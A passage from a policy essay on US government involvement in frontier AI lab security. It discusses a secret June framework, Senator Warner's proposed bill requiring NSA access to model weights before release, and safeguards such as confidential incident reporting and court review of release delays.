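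The article doesn't name those models, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were sensible. Part of the story has firmer support, because OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat.

The government has good reasons to be involved. A model that can break encryption could expose banks, hospitals and the government's own messages, and a lab's executives have neither the authority nor the information to judge that danger for the whole country. Some intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work and finish it. If labs could reliably keep such research from a foreign state, officials would have one less reason to ask them to stop. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the matter "smart, proactive thinking".

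Critics mostly object to the secrecy and to how much officials can decide without rules. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The government had not published the resulting framework by October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) says it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Members of Congress attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*). Some in the industry even wished for Biden-style regulation (PYMNTS, 2026, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*).

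The worst effect on shared security would be that labs kept break-ins to themselves. If a lab found an intruder two weeks before a planned model launch, reporting the break-in could bring expert help from the NSA, but it could also give officials a reason to delay the launch by 30 days, at a cost of $820 million. The lab's executives might decide to investigate quietly and report later, and its rivals would lose those weeks of warning.

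### A bill that would send the weights to NSA

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would make part of the voluntary arrangement compulsory. A company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, which avoids the problems of a compute threshold.

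The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. NIST, the Commerce Secretary, CISA, NSA and the Treasury would each choose members, and outside experts, some from AI companies, would join them. Members would need Top Secret clearances. The board would design the tests and recommend security measures, including ways to assess the risk from a company's own staff. Companies could report security incidents to NIST voluntarily and in confidence.

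The attorney general would enforce the access rule with fines of at least $100,000 a day after a lab had been given seven days to comply. A lab fined the minimum every day for a year would owe $36.5 million.

The access rule could make weights less secure. If every lab sent a copy, NSA would hold the weights of every leading American model, and a single breach could expose them all. The agency has already lost control of some of its own hacking tools. Congress could reduce this risk by having NSA's testers work on the lab's premises or through a guarded connection. The rule also applies only when a company puts a model on the market, so it would not cover a model that a lab uses privately for research, which is the main case that the SL5 draft addresses.

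### Safeguards

Labs would share more if the people who help them were separate from the people who can punish them. Aviation had this problem in the 1970s, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which removes names before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, except after accidents or crimes.

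A security service for labs could follow the same rule with a similar exception. Its staff would not share ordinary incident reports and test results with regulators, buyers or export officials, but would have to tell them if someone stole a dangerous model. The exception has to be narrow and in writing, or labs will assume it covers everything.

Limits on how the government uses what labs share would also protect them. The 2015 law on sharing cyber information generally bars officials from using the indicators they receive to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. But that law may soon lapse, and it doesn't clearly cover test reports, staff files or model weights. The June order calls for rules on intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether those rules would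 stop NSA from using a test copy in its own operations. Warner's access rule doesn't set such a limit.

A lab can't check whether an intelligence agency keeps its promises about separation and limits on use, so someone else outside the agency has to. A small panel with security clearances could examine the agency's records of who opened a lab's data and why. Each year it could also publish how many models the government delayed, for how long and on what general grounds. Those figures would show how often NSA slows models down, while revealing little to a foreign spy.

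Courts could provide another check when the government blocks a release. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there. Under a similar rule for models, officials could immediately impose a short delay but would have to persuade a judge before extending it. Much of the evidence would be secret, so the judge would have to hear it in private, and the lab might need a lawyer with a security clearance to respond to it.

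Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the June shutdown as evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable system. This need for stability is a good reason to put the safeguards in a law. An executive order can create a panel or forbid a use of data, but the president who signed it can quickly withdraw it after the labs have handed over their logs.
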